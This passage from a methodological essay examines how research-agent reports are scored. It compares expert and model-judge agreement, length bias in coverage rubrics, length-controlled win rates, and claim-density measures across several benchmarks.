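Hwang and colleagues found an error of this kind. The table shows how the experts and the score ranked the six systems on the full dataset.

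| System | Experts' rank | Score's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute's ScholarQA system | 1 | 1 |
| Small fine-tuned version | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Four of the 15 pairs of systems are in the wrong order, and three of those four involve Elicit, a research assistant for scientific literature. Without Elicit, the system-level tau-b rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and to 1.00 where the experts agreed. Hwang and colleagues suspect that converting every report to the same format made Elicit's reports less readable. In a separate check of citations, researchers often found Elicit's claims confusing. Whatever the cause, adding more questions would not correct Elicit's rank.

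Six systems are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The two rankings in the table agree on 11 of the 15 pairs of systems and disagree on 4, which gives a tau of (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. This is slightly above the published 0.40, perhaps because the published figure averages two sets of questions. Of the 720 possible orderings of six systems, 98 have four or fewer pairs in the wrong order, so a random ranking would do at least this well about 14% of the time.

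A coverage score is most useful for comparing agents over many questions when the agents differ widely in quality. Averaging over questions reduces random scoring errors, but it doesn't help someone choosing between two drafts of one report. Training an agent on the score also averages out random errors, but it rewards the agent for whatever the score consistently overvalues.

### What an agreement rate depends on

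Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for different subsets of their systems, using the experts' ranking to decide which were best and worst.

| Systems compared | Two experts | Score and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| One strong, one weak | 73.1% | 83.7% |

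The same scoring method matched experts 43% or 84% of the time, depending on which reports it compared. An evaluator can therefore report higher agreement by including a weak system, without improving the scoring method. A developer comparing a new version of an agent with the last one is in a situation closer to the 43% case.

Measured agreement between experts also depends on how ties are counted. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They write that giving half credit in these cases would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. The second figure can't be right as described, since half credit for every disagreement would give only 77.5%. Still, a more lenient rule would raise agreement a lot.

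Hwang and colleagues also compiled agreement rates from other benchmarks that use pairwise preferences, including OpenScholar (Asai and colleagues, 2024), ResearchQA (Li and colleagues, 2025), DeepResearchGym (Coelho and colleagues, 2025) and DeepResearch Bench, which scores a report against a reference report.

| Benchmark | Systems | Between people | Score and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
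| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* | 4 | not given | 61.1% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 |

The figures in the last column are not comparable enough to rank these scoring methods. DeepResearchGym's figures are kappas, while the others are percentages. The benchmarks compare different numbers of systems, and some sets of systems are probably easier to separate than others. Some rubrics cover only content, while others include organisation and writing. The gap between the two columns is also a poor guide. It is 9 points for ResearchQA and 3.4 for ScholarQA-CS2, but a small gap is easier to achieve when people hardly agree with one another.

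The annotators' expertise may also matter. The ScholarQA-CS2 score matched experts' preferences in 65.0% of pairs for questions in or near their fields, and in 57.3% for questions they had written themselves. Hwang and colleagues conclude that model judges imitate a general researcher better than a specialist. But with so few pairs, the difference could easily be chance, and the two settings also used different questions and differed in one of the six systems.

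In a follow-up that gives better evidence, Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 passages whose relevance they and the judge had disagreed about, along with the judge's reasons where available. The experts insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time, both on questions near their field and on questions they had written. They often switched to the judge's answer on questions near their field, but were more likely to call the difference a matter of opinion on questions they had written.

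### Giving the judge expert guidance

If judges fail because they don't know the subject, specialists could tell them what to look for. *DEER* tests this idea on 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields. Domain experts adapted the tasks from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions for language models. The judge scores every report on the same 101 coverage and quality items, giving each item a score from 1 to 10. For each task, an expert also wrote guidance that lists what an adequate report should include, as statements the judge can check. A second expert in the same field reviewed the guidance.

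The researchers added these elements one at a time and compared five model judges with human experts on 45 reports, each rated by two experts in its subject. The last column of the table below gives Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of how consistently the five judges scored the same reports.

| What the judge received | Pairwise agreement with experts | Pearson correlation with experts | Consistency between judges |
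|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions added | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 101 rubric items added | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance added | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Two human experts compared | 0.79 | 0.81 | not applicable |

The general checklist of 101 items did no better than a short list of dimensions such as analytical soundness and structural coherence. Task-specific guidance on the subject raised agreement by eight points and made the judges more consistent. That guidance is also a checklist, since it lists the content a report on the task should cover.

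*DEER* is therefore good evidence against the claim that checklist-based scores cannot follow expert judgment, but it doesn't show that a simple coverage score can. The judge used the guidance to grade quality on a scale, along with items on reasoning and structure, rather than just counting how many required points the report mentioned. No version used the guidance alone to compute coverage, so the experiment can't separate the value of the guidance from the value of the broader grading.

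The judge's score of 0.84, against 0.79 between experts, does not mean that it is better than an expert, because the order reverses when the measure is correlation (0.73 for the judge and 0.81 between experts). The sample of 45 reports is also small. The method needs a specialist to write guidance for every task, which is practical for a fixed benchmark but not for each new question a user asks.

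### Selecting items that separate reports

In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to improve rubric items without having experts write them. They collected reports from ten commercial systems on 104 questions that users had asked a financial research service, such as whether an aluminium company was a good long-term investment. Language models used these reports to write 14,450 candidate yes-or-no items. Three model judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) then marked each report against every item for its question.

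The first filter kept only items where all three judges agreed on whether each of the ten reports met the item, which left 3,687. The second removed 1,056 items that every report met and 31 that none met, leaving 2,600.

To check the marking, three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each marked a sample of 4,052 report-item combinations. The analysts' majority answer matched the judges' majority answer 90.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.81. Individual analysts agreed with one another 81.1% of the time on average. The judges can evidently tell whether a financial report meets an item.

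Luan and colleagues present the second filter as making the benchmark better at separating systems. The gap between the best and worst systems grew from 25.6 to 36.4 percentage points, and the ranking stayed the same. Both results follow from arithmetic. From the published percentages, Kimi, the best system, met about 2,579 of the 3,687 items, and Perplexity, the worst, met about 1,634. The filter removed 1,056 passes from each, leaving 1,523 and 578. The difference is 945 items both before and after, and only the denominator changed:

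$$\frac{945}{3687} \approx 25.6\% \qquad \frac{945}{2600} \approx 36.3\%$$

Removing an item that every report meets can't change the ranking, because the item adds the same number of points to every total. Filtering out such items makes scores easier to read and reduces the work of marking, but it gives no new evidence about which report is better.

The first filter can change the ranking, and it may tilt the rubric towards items that are easy to check. When one model marked the same items three times, it changed its answer on 10.0% of items about insight and 6.9% of items about following instructions. A rule that requires unanimity is therefore likely to remove a larger share of the insight items.

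The analysts never said which report they preferred. An item can distinguish reports reliably and still cover something the reader doesn't need, so this study doesn't resolve the objection that the report with better coverage may not be the one readers prefer. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026) use preferences earlier, by extracting checklist facts from pairs of winning and losing answers.

### Long reports that mislead the judge

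All of these methods need a judge that can read a long report and notice what matters. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with LongJudgeBench, which combines six datasets with expert judgments. The texts average about 9,250 tokens. Two of the datasets consist of research reports. One has 200 Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench in plain text, and the other has 640 new reports in Chinese and English with their original layout, tables and figures.

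Chen and colleagues tested eight judges, counting Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode as two. Giving the judges a rubric raised their average accuracy from 55% to 71% on the plain-text reports, but only from 42% to 48% on the new, more realistic ones. An accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because a judge must also match the experts when they call a tie.

Rubrics made some judgments less accurate. Average accuracy fell from 58% with a plain prompt to 49% with a rubric for the content of scientific surveys, and from 52% to 48% for the insight of clinical reviews. Giving judges a reference text as well as a rubric did not reliably help either, and the longer prompts sometimes exceeded the judge's input limit.

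One report shows how a judge can mistake broad coverage for a good answer. A user wanted to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst with Gaussian, a chemistry program, but didn't know how the molecule would be oriented and so had trouble choosing a direction for the field. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly about the program's commands, another simulation package and other general topics. Only a few sentences dealt with orientation. Qwen3-Max gave the report 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

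A rubric item on handling uncertain orientation might have caught this if it had a high weight and the judge did not accept a passing mention. If the item had a lower weight, the report could have made up the lost points on the general topics.

In another case, the judge lacked the necessary subject knowledge. A user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a communication method that Anthropic had recently released. The report, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly described a different streaming feature in Anthropic's API. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the report 8.85, compared with a human score of 5.37. A rubric item that only asked for an explanation of streaming would have left room for the same mistake, but an expert's note that the two features differ could have helped the judge avoid it.

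## Report length and coverage scores

Longer reports may earn higher coverage scores because they contain more of what the rubric asks for, or because the model judge favors length itself. Both explanations predict the same correlation between length and score, so an evaluator can't tell from the correlation alone which is right. A better test is to set the length in advance, or to change it without changing the content.

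### Correlations in existing reports

Sharma and colleagues measured the correlation between report length and rubric score for each of their three agents. For Google's and OpenAI's agents, it was about 0.24 to 0.28 in the paper's main text and 0.20 to 0.28 in its appendix. It was lowest for Perplexity's agent, which wrote the shortest reports. Even a correlation of 0.28 means that length accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. The estimates are also rough, because with 101 reports per agent, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.42.

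Each agent wrote one report per question, so these correlations compare reports on different questions. They could understate the effect of length if an agent writes more but scores lower on difficult questions, or overstate it if well-documented subjects lead to reports that are both longer and more complete.

Sharma and colleagues think longer reports score higher mainly because they cover more rubric items, and they see the correlation as partly a sign of genuine information density. But a longer report can score higher and still be less dense. Google's reports averaged 12,153 tokens and scored 0.677, while Perplexity's averaged 3,664 tokens and scored 0.566, so Google's agent used 3.3 times as many tokens for a score only 20% higher. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that judges may favour length even when they mark one item at a time. They say that testing this would require varying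 a report's length while holding its information constant.

Scores that measure more than coverage need not rise with length. In *DEER*, word count had almost no correlation with the average quality score across 800 reports. Length also had little association with score within most of the 50 tasks, which had 16 reports each, so the overall result doesn't come from large opposite effects cancelling out. But the judge in that study grades reasoning and structure as well as content, so a plain coverage score might still rise with length.

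### How a within-question correlation can mislead

Comparing answers to the same question removes differences between questions, but the result can still be misleading. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Each model answered at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave six answers per question. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, using whatever official answers and scoring rules the exam boards had published.

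Among answers to the same question, longer ones usually scored higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. But Luna's answers were less than half as long as Sonnet 5's on average (about 230 characters versus 520), and their average scores were nearly the same (0.868 and 0.875).

Six invented answers to one question show how both results can be true.

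| Answer | Characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Terse writer, first version | 200 | 0.82 |
| Terse writer, second version | 230 | 0.84 |
| Terse writer, third version | 260 | 0.95 |
| Wordy writer, first version | 480 | 0.86 |
| Wordy writer, second version | 520 | 0.87 |
| Wordy writer, third version | 560 | 0.88 |

The rank correlation between length and score across the six answers is 0.66, because each writer's longer versions score higher than its shorter ones. But both writers have an average score of 0.87, even though the terse writer averages 230 characters and the wordy one 520. Extra length improves an answer when it adds a missing point, but not when it only uses more words for the same points.

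Lin concludes that the exam judges gave credit for the criteria an answer covered, not for its length. The three sets of Luna answers support this, since their scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 though their lengths hardly differed. At the highest effort level, Luna's 234-character answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet 5's 538-character answers.

The comparison includes only two models, though, and each wrote at its own typical length. The averages could also be equal if Sonnet 5's answers covered slightly less of the rubric and the judges gave a small bonus for length. Ruling this out would require giving the judges a short and a long version of the same answer.

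Most of the exam questions also had an official answer, which research questions seldom have. When Lin removed the scoring criteria and official answers for 12 of the questions, scores rose by 0.074 on average and the judges agreed with one another much less. Judges might also be more easily swayed by length without this guidance, but the length analysis covers only the original grading. The exam answers were a few hundred characters long, far shorter than a research report, and no human marked them.

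### Adding and deleting text

In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the experiment Sharma and colleagues wanted. They derived 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports and grouped them under the questions analysts regularly ask, such as what gives a company an advantage over its competitors. Deleting content from agents' reports lowered the scores for the affected questions, while padding the reports produced no detectable increase.

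This is good evidence that the extra length did not raise the scores by itself. The marking procedure probably helps, because it should remove most irrelevant text before marking begins. The judge first picks out the passages relevant to each question, a program copies them word for word, and the judge then marks the checkpoints against those copies. A judge that marks every item against the whole report could respond differently to padding, as Qwen3-Max seems to have done with the 12,000-token chemistry report.

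Length can still cause problems despite the experiment's result. A padded report gets the same score but takes longer to read. An agent's extra text is also rarely pure padding. Some of the background and examples it adds will happen to match a rubric item, and even a judge with no bias towards length would give credit for that.

### Writing to a target length

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write shorter or longer reports and scored the results. Their benchmark has 144 questions, each based on a tree of linked Wikipedia topics. The main subject is at the root, ten research directions branch off it, and each direction continues for up to two more links. Each link is a rubric item, such as the fact that the 1980 game *Rogue* gave the roguelike genre its name. A question has about 306 items.

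The benchmark scores breadth and depth separately. Breadth gives the ten directions equal weight, while depth gives the most weight to the directions that a report develops furthest. Overall coverage is the square root of their product. A report with 25% breadth and 64% depth scores 40%, which is below the ordinary average of 44.5%, so a high score in one doesn't fully make up for a low score in the other.

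Huang and colleagues ran seven models with the same research framework, copy of Wikipedia and search budget. Models that wrote longer reports tended to have higher coverage, with a correlation of 0.96 between the published averages for length and coverage. Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 630 words and 32.0% coverage, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max averaged 2,302 words and 47.9%.

Across all 16 agents in the study, the correlation between report length and coverage score is only 0.41. Grok 4.5 scored 51.0% with 1,732 words, while Qwen Deep Research scored 35.2% with 4,076. Longer reports can also score lower on individual questions. On a question about the restaurant chain Horn & Hardart, GLM 5.2 scored 29.2% with 2,214 words, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45.5% with 1,372.

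Huang and colleagues then reran the seven models on 24 questions, one from each subject area, with a target of 1,200 words and the same research settings. The table gives average coverage and length on those 24 questions.

| Model | Original coverage | Coverage with target | Original words | Words with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 49.1% | 43.3% | 2,252 | 1,198 |
| GLM 5.2 | 45.2% | 44.3% | 1,622 | 1,496 |
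| MiniMax M3 | 45.1% | 41.9% | 1,899 | 1,350 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.2% | 38.2% | 1,448 | 1,225 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 38.1% | 1,308 | 1,239 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 35.8% | 33.4% | 878 | 1,163 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.1% | 34.0% | 643 | 1,035 |

The ranking changed little, with 19 of the 21 pairs of models staying in the same order. GLM 5.2 overtook Qwen3.8 Max, perhaps because it wrote about 300 more words in the rerun. Gemma 4 overtook Qwen3.7 Plus despite writing less.

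The differences between models shrank much more in the rerun than you would guess from the ranking. Huang and colleagues point out that Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro still differed by 5.2 percentage points when their reports were similar in length. But the gap had been 12.3 points when Qwen's reports were 72% longer, so more than half of it disappeared. The gap between the best and worst of the seven models fell from 17.0 points to 10.9.

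Qwen3.8 Max, which wrote the longest reports, gained less and less from added length. When it cut its text by 47%, its score fell by only 12%. The effect of length is less clear for the other models. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a third more and scored lower, while DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote slightly less and scored higher. The paper gives no margins of error for the rerun, so changes of one or two points could be due to chance.

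Some models also missed the length target. GLM 5.2 exceeded it by 25% on average and MiniMax M3 by 12%, while Gemma 4 fell 14% short. GLM had cut its reports by only 8%, so its small loss of coverage is weak evidence of how it would do in 1,200 words. Evaluators who want reports of equal length have to check each one, and either reject those that miss the target or ask the agent to revise them.

### Whether equal length is a fair test

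Huang and colleagues treat the rerun as a side test and let agents choose their own length in the main benchmark. They argue that holding reports to the same length changes what the benchmark measures, because agents must then compress their findings and decide what to leave out. Their rubric supports this argument, since it has about 306 items per question. A 1,200-word report has fewer than four words for each item, so no agent could cover them all.

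Agents leave out much of what they retrieve even without a word limit. Huang and colleagues scored the material that the seven models had retrieved for 24 questions. Of the items that this material fully covered, 47% were no longer fully covered in the final reports. Qwen3.8 Max, which writes the longest reports, kept 66% of these items, and Qwen3.7 Plus kept 36%. Length doesn't fully explain the differences, since Gemma 4 wrote the shortest reports and kept 51%. A coverage score therefore already depends on how an agent selects from what it has found, and a word limit makes selection matter more.

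Whether a test should fix the length of reports depends on which readers the evaluator has in mind. Someone with ten minutes to read needs the agent that covers the most important points in a short report, so a fixed length suits them. Someone preparing a literature review may want everything relevant and be willing to search through it, so an open-ended test is a better fit. In either test, a rubric with hundreds of minor facts could still reward a report that selects its content poorly.

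### Removing length with a regression

When an evaluator can't rerun the agents, a statistical model can estimate how they would have compared at equal length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to AlpacaEval, which tests chat models on 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

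The win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but its win rate rose to 64.3% when Dubois and colleagues prompted it to answer with as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\tanh\frac{L_m - L_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

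The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is how much better the model is than the baseline in general. The middle term accounts for length, where $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. The last term allows for instructions that suit either the model or the baseline more than the other.

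After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. Suppose the general difference is 0.2, $\phi$ is 0.8, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, and the instruction suits both models equally. The fitted probability is $\sigma(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.76)$, or about 69%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(0.2)$, or about 55%.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers from chat models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, the judge had favored long answers more than human voters did. These correlations compare whole systems on short answers to fairly simple instructions,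 so they don't show that the correction would pick the better of two research reports.

### When the correction removes real quality

The regression doesn't account for the content of the extra words. In a hypothetical example, an agent adds a section on risks to half of its reports. The section makes these reports much longer than the baseline reports, and readers prefer them 80% of the time because the section is useful. The agent's other reports omit the section and are the same length as the baseline reports, and readers prefer them 50% of the time. The agent's overall win rate is 65%.

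A regression with a length term would fit these results perfectly by attributing the whole advantage to length. Setting the term to zero would then give a corrected win rate of 50%, so the agent would get no credit for a section that readers wanted. The win rates and lengths could have been the same if the extra text had been padding that a biased judge liked. The correction would be right only if the text were padding, and the evaluator could not determine that from the data.

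The same mistake can favour a report that leaves things out. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack in which they cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%. A simple version of the length correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness rather than to missing content. A penalty on large length effects reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A research agent could similarly gain by abandoning difficult questions after a paragraph.

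Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length comparison as a simplifying assumption. It is reasonable for chat answers if much of the extra length is style, but harder to defend for coverage scores, because each additional point takes some words to make. Coverage scores would therefore correlate with length even if the judge were perfectly accurate, and removing all of that correlation would penalise agents for answering more of the question.

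An evaluator could add a measure of content to the regression, such as the number of supported claims in each report. The length term would then estimate the effect of extra words among reports with similar amounts of content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) makes a related distinction by testing separately how "information mass" and "desirability" influence judged quality. If every long report also has many claims, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

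Each agent also needs to have written some long and some short reports. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and that the corrected win rates can be inaccurate when a model's answers are all of similar length. If an agent always writes 9,000 words, there is no evidence of how it would do in 2,000. Comparing only reports of similar length, as Liu and colleagues do with length-matched pairs, avoids this extrapolation but leaves out such an agent altogether. The *Anchored Preference Optimization* paper suggests prompting chat models for shorter or longer answers, which could also work for research agents if they keep to the requested length better than GLM 5.2 and Gemma 4 did.

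## Counting supported claims per token

An evaluator can measure density, the number of distinct supported claims per token, instead of correcting for length with a regression. A report with 30 distinct supported claims in 2,000 tokens has a density of 15 claims per 1,000 tokens. Several choices the evaluator makes before dividing can change the result.

### From a report to a count

The evaluator first removes links and reference lists, because a web address can take up dozens of tokens. Adding 24 links of 40 tokens each to a 1,200-token report raises its length to 2,160 tokens and cuts its density by 44%. The evaluator also needs to record which link belongs to which statement for the support check. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to strip citations from reports before a judge grades their quality. The prompt includes instructions to keep everything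 else but also to make the text read smoothly, so the model may reword some sentences. A program that only deletes links and citation marks is safer when length matters.

Next, a language model splits the text into claims. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests agents on financial questions, allows one value, event, attribution or causal mechanism per claim. It keeps only statements that someone could check against an outside source, which rules out opinions, predictions and recommendations. That makes sense for a fact check, but a recommendation may be what the user asked for. In the heat pump example, the advice to insulate the house first would add nothing to the count.

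Models also miss claims. *Peerify* (2026) compares models that extract claims from peer reviews. Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B had a precision of 0.889, so most of what it extracted was right, but its F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of claims it found), was only 0.707. These figures imply a recall of about 0.59. GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 0.915, mostly because it found more claims, but cost more to run. Layout also affects how much a method finds. In *AFCS* (2026), which extracts facts from wiki articles, a method designed for lists and tables found 82.4% of the facts in them, while a simpler method found 48.7%. With the simpler method, a report's measured density could fall just because it presents its findings in a table.

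The third step merges duplicates, so that a fact in both the summary and the body counts once. The evaluator has to decide how similar two claims must be to be merged. For example, "Sales rose 12% in 2024" and "sales rose sharply in 2024" could count as one claim or two.

The evaluator then checks whether each claim is supported. In *CompareDR*, a judge decides separately whether the source cited in the report supports the claim and whether the available evidence as a whole does. A source that backs only part of a claim gives partial support, which other evaluators could count as 1, 0.5 or 0. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* grades support on a scale and reports the average grade and the share of claims with full support.

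The choice of checker can matter even more. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic checkers on 621 sentences from research reports, which experts had labelled over several rounds of review. Four older checkers were right 52.5% to 58.5% of the time. One of them, VeriScore, recognised 37% of the supported sentences. GPT Researcher, used as a checker, recognised 98.9% of them but also accepted many unsupported ones. The published figures imply that about 61 of every 100 sentences were supported, but VeriScore would count roughly 30 and GPT Researcher roughly 90.

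The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, was 83.4% accurate but cost $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%. Experts aren't an easy alternative, since specialists working alone in their own fields were right on 60.8% of claims with known answers. The researchers had deliberately falsified most of those claims.

A supported claim can still be irrelevant, like the sentence about radiator designs in the padded heat pump answer. SAFE, another of the older checkers, has a step that removes irrelevant claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports an objection from Song and colleagues (2024) that this step also removes many verifiable claims. A strict relevance check lowers the density of reports with a lot of background, while a lenient one counts padding as content.

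Finally, the evaluator divides by the number of tokens. Each family of language models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same report might have 1,200 tokens with one tokenizer and 1,400 with another. Language can make a larger difference, because tokenizers built mainly from English text often need more tokens for the same content in other languages. If a report with 24 supported claims takes 1,200 tokens in English and its translation takes 1,800, the densities are 20 and 13.3 claims per 1,000 tokens. Half of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench are in Chinese and half in English, so an average density over all of them would be hard to interpret. Evaluators should use one tokenizer throughout and compare only reports in the same language.

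### How finely to split claims

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) notes that researchers have long disagreed about what counts as a single claim. It defines an atomic claim as a minimal fact that describes a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. The claim must also be verifiable and make sense out of context, but this definition still leaves a lot of room for judgement.

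In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied six methods of splitting text into claims to the same biographies, which 12 language models had written about 500 people. They counted only claims that the original sentence supported, so inventing claims couldn't raise a method's count. The coarsest method produced an average of 20.0 supported claims per biography, the finest produced 42.3, and the others produced between 27 and about 32. The finest method splits each sentence into single properties and relations, so "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician" becomes one claim about her nationality and another about her profession.

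The method used to split a text into claims can by itself more than double the text's measured density. Density figures from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same method.

Using one method for every report removes much of the problem, but some sentences still split into claims more easily than others. *MedSNIP* (2026), which checks medical answers, has a fine rule for consumer questions and a coarse one for clinical cases. Under the fine rule, a sentence listing drowsiness, dizziness and confusion as side effects contains three claims. The coarse rule usually treats a sentence as one claim, even if it contains a chain of causes. If an evaluator splits lists but keeps causal chains whole, an agent gets credit for three claims when it names three side effects, but only one when it explains why a drug causes drowsiness.

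Splitting also determines how much an error lowers the count. If a sentence makes four statements and one is false, an evaluator who splits the sentence counts three supported claims. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues keep sentences whole to avoid splitting mistakes. They treat a sentence as unsupported if any part of it is unsupported, so the same sentence would add nothing to their count.

### Two reports on the same question

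In this invented example, two reports answer the same question, and all 20 rubric items have equal weight.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Supported claims | 24 | 48 |
| Rubric items met | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Coverage score | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Supported claims per 1,000 tokens | 20 | 10 |
| Rubric items met per 1,000 tokens | 13.3 | 3.5 |

Report B has the higher coverage score, and Report A has the higher density. Marginal density compares the extra claims in the longer report with its extra length:

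$$\frac{48 - 24}{4{,}800 - 1{,}200} = \frac{24}{3{,}600} \approx 6.7 \text{ claims per 1,000 tokens}$$

B's density is the length-weighted average of A's density and the marginal density: 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 6.7 = 10. The extra text is a third as dense as A, although B as a whole is half as dense. At 250 words a minute and about three words per four tokens, A takes under four minutes to read and B takes more than 14.

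Suppose the question is whether a patient can take two drugs together. Every number in the table would be the same whether B's extra rubric item was a warning about a dangerous interaction or the year a regulator approved one of the drugs. With the warning, B is clearly the better report, even though it takes the patient ten more minutes to read. With the approval year, most patients would be better off with A.

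Marginal density also compares only totals, so it doesn't show which claims the reports share. If they share only 10 supported claims, B adds 38 but omits 14 of A's. The coverage scores can hide the same kind of exchange, since B could miss three items that A meets and meet four that A misses. An evaluator has to match the claims one by one to find out what a reader gains and loses by choosing the longer report.

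Unsupported claims affect density only through the tokens they take up. If A has one unsupported claim and B has 12, the densities are still 20 and 10, but B's reader has many more possible errors to catch.

### FACT, a count without a length

DeepResearch Bench has two evaluation methods. RACE grades a report's quality against a reference report. FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness) counts supported claims but doesn't divide the count by the report's length.

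FACT uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge. The judge lists the statements in a report, each paired with the link cited for it. If several statements with the same link describe exactly the same fact, the judge keeps only one. Another program then fetches the text of each linked page, and the judge decides whether that text supports the statement. Du and colleagues compared these decisions with human verdicts on 100 pairs. The judge agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts.

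FACT reports two averages over the set of tasks $T$. If a report has $N_{u,t}$ distinct pairs on task $t$, of which $N_{s,t}$ are supported, then

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} \frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}} \qquad \text{effective citations} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} N_{s,t}$$

A report with no pairs gets an accuracy of 0 on that task. These were the results for four research agents in spring 2025.

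| Agent | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.21 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.79 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.26 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.15 |

Gemini had 3.6 times as many effective citations as Perplexity, but FACT can't distinguish a dense report from a long one. Length probably explains most of the difference. Sharma and colleagues measured average lengths of 12,153 and 3,664 tokens for the two companies' agents. At those lengths, Gemini would have about 9.2 effective citations per 1,000 tokens and Perplexity about 8.5. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different questions and perhaps different versions of the agents.

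Reports with more citations also contain more unsupported ones. At these accuracy rates, a Gemini report would have about 25 unsupported pairs and a Perplexity report three or four.

FACT merges duplicate claims only when they share a link, so a fact stated twice with a different page cited each time counts twice. It also ignores claims without citations. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that these are often claims an agent has put together from several documents.

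*DEER* also counts claims without dividing by length, but it caps the score at 10. A report gets one point for up to 15 supported or self-evidently valid claims and another for each further 15 or part of 15. If only supported claims counted, Report A would score 2 and Report B would score 4. Claims beyond the 136th add nothing, but up to that point a longer report can raise the score and cannot lower it.

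*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) uses "claim density" to mean the number of claims per memo, without dividing by length. The requested length was 900 to 1,200 words, and OpenAI's Codex averaged 63.2 claims per memo, compared with 49.8 for Claude. If Codex had written 1,200 words and Claude 900, Claude would have had slightly more claims per word. The paper acknowledges that its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length and that more claims also give the reader more to check.

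### Short answers that are dense but incomplete

A high density can result from leaving things out. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave chat models small wording restrictions, such as a ban on commas or the word "the". The models could have rephrased the same content, but they often wrote much shorter answers. Qwen-2.5-7B explained how vaccines work in 402 words without a restriction and in 55 words when it had to avoid "the".

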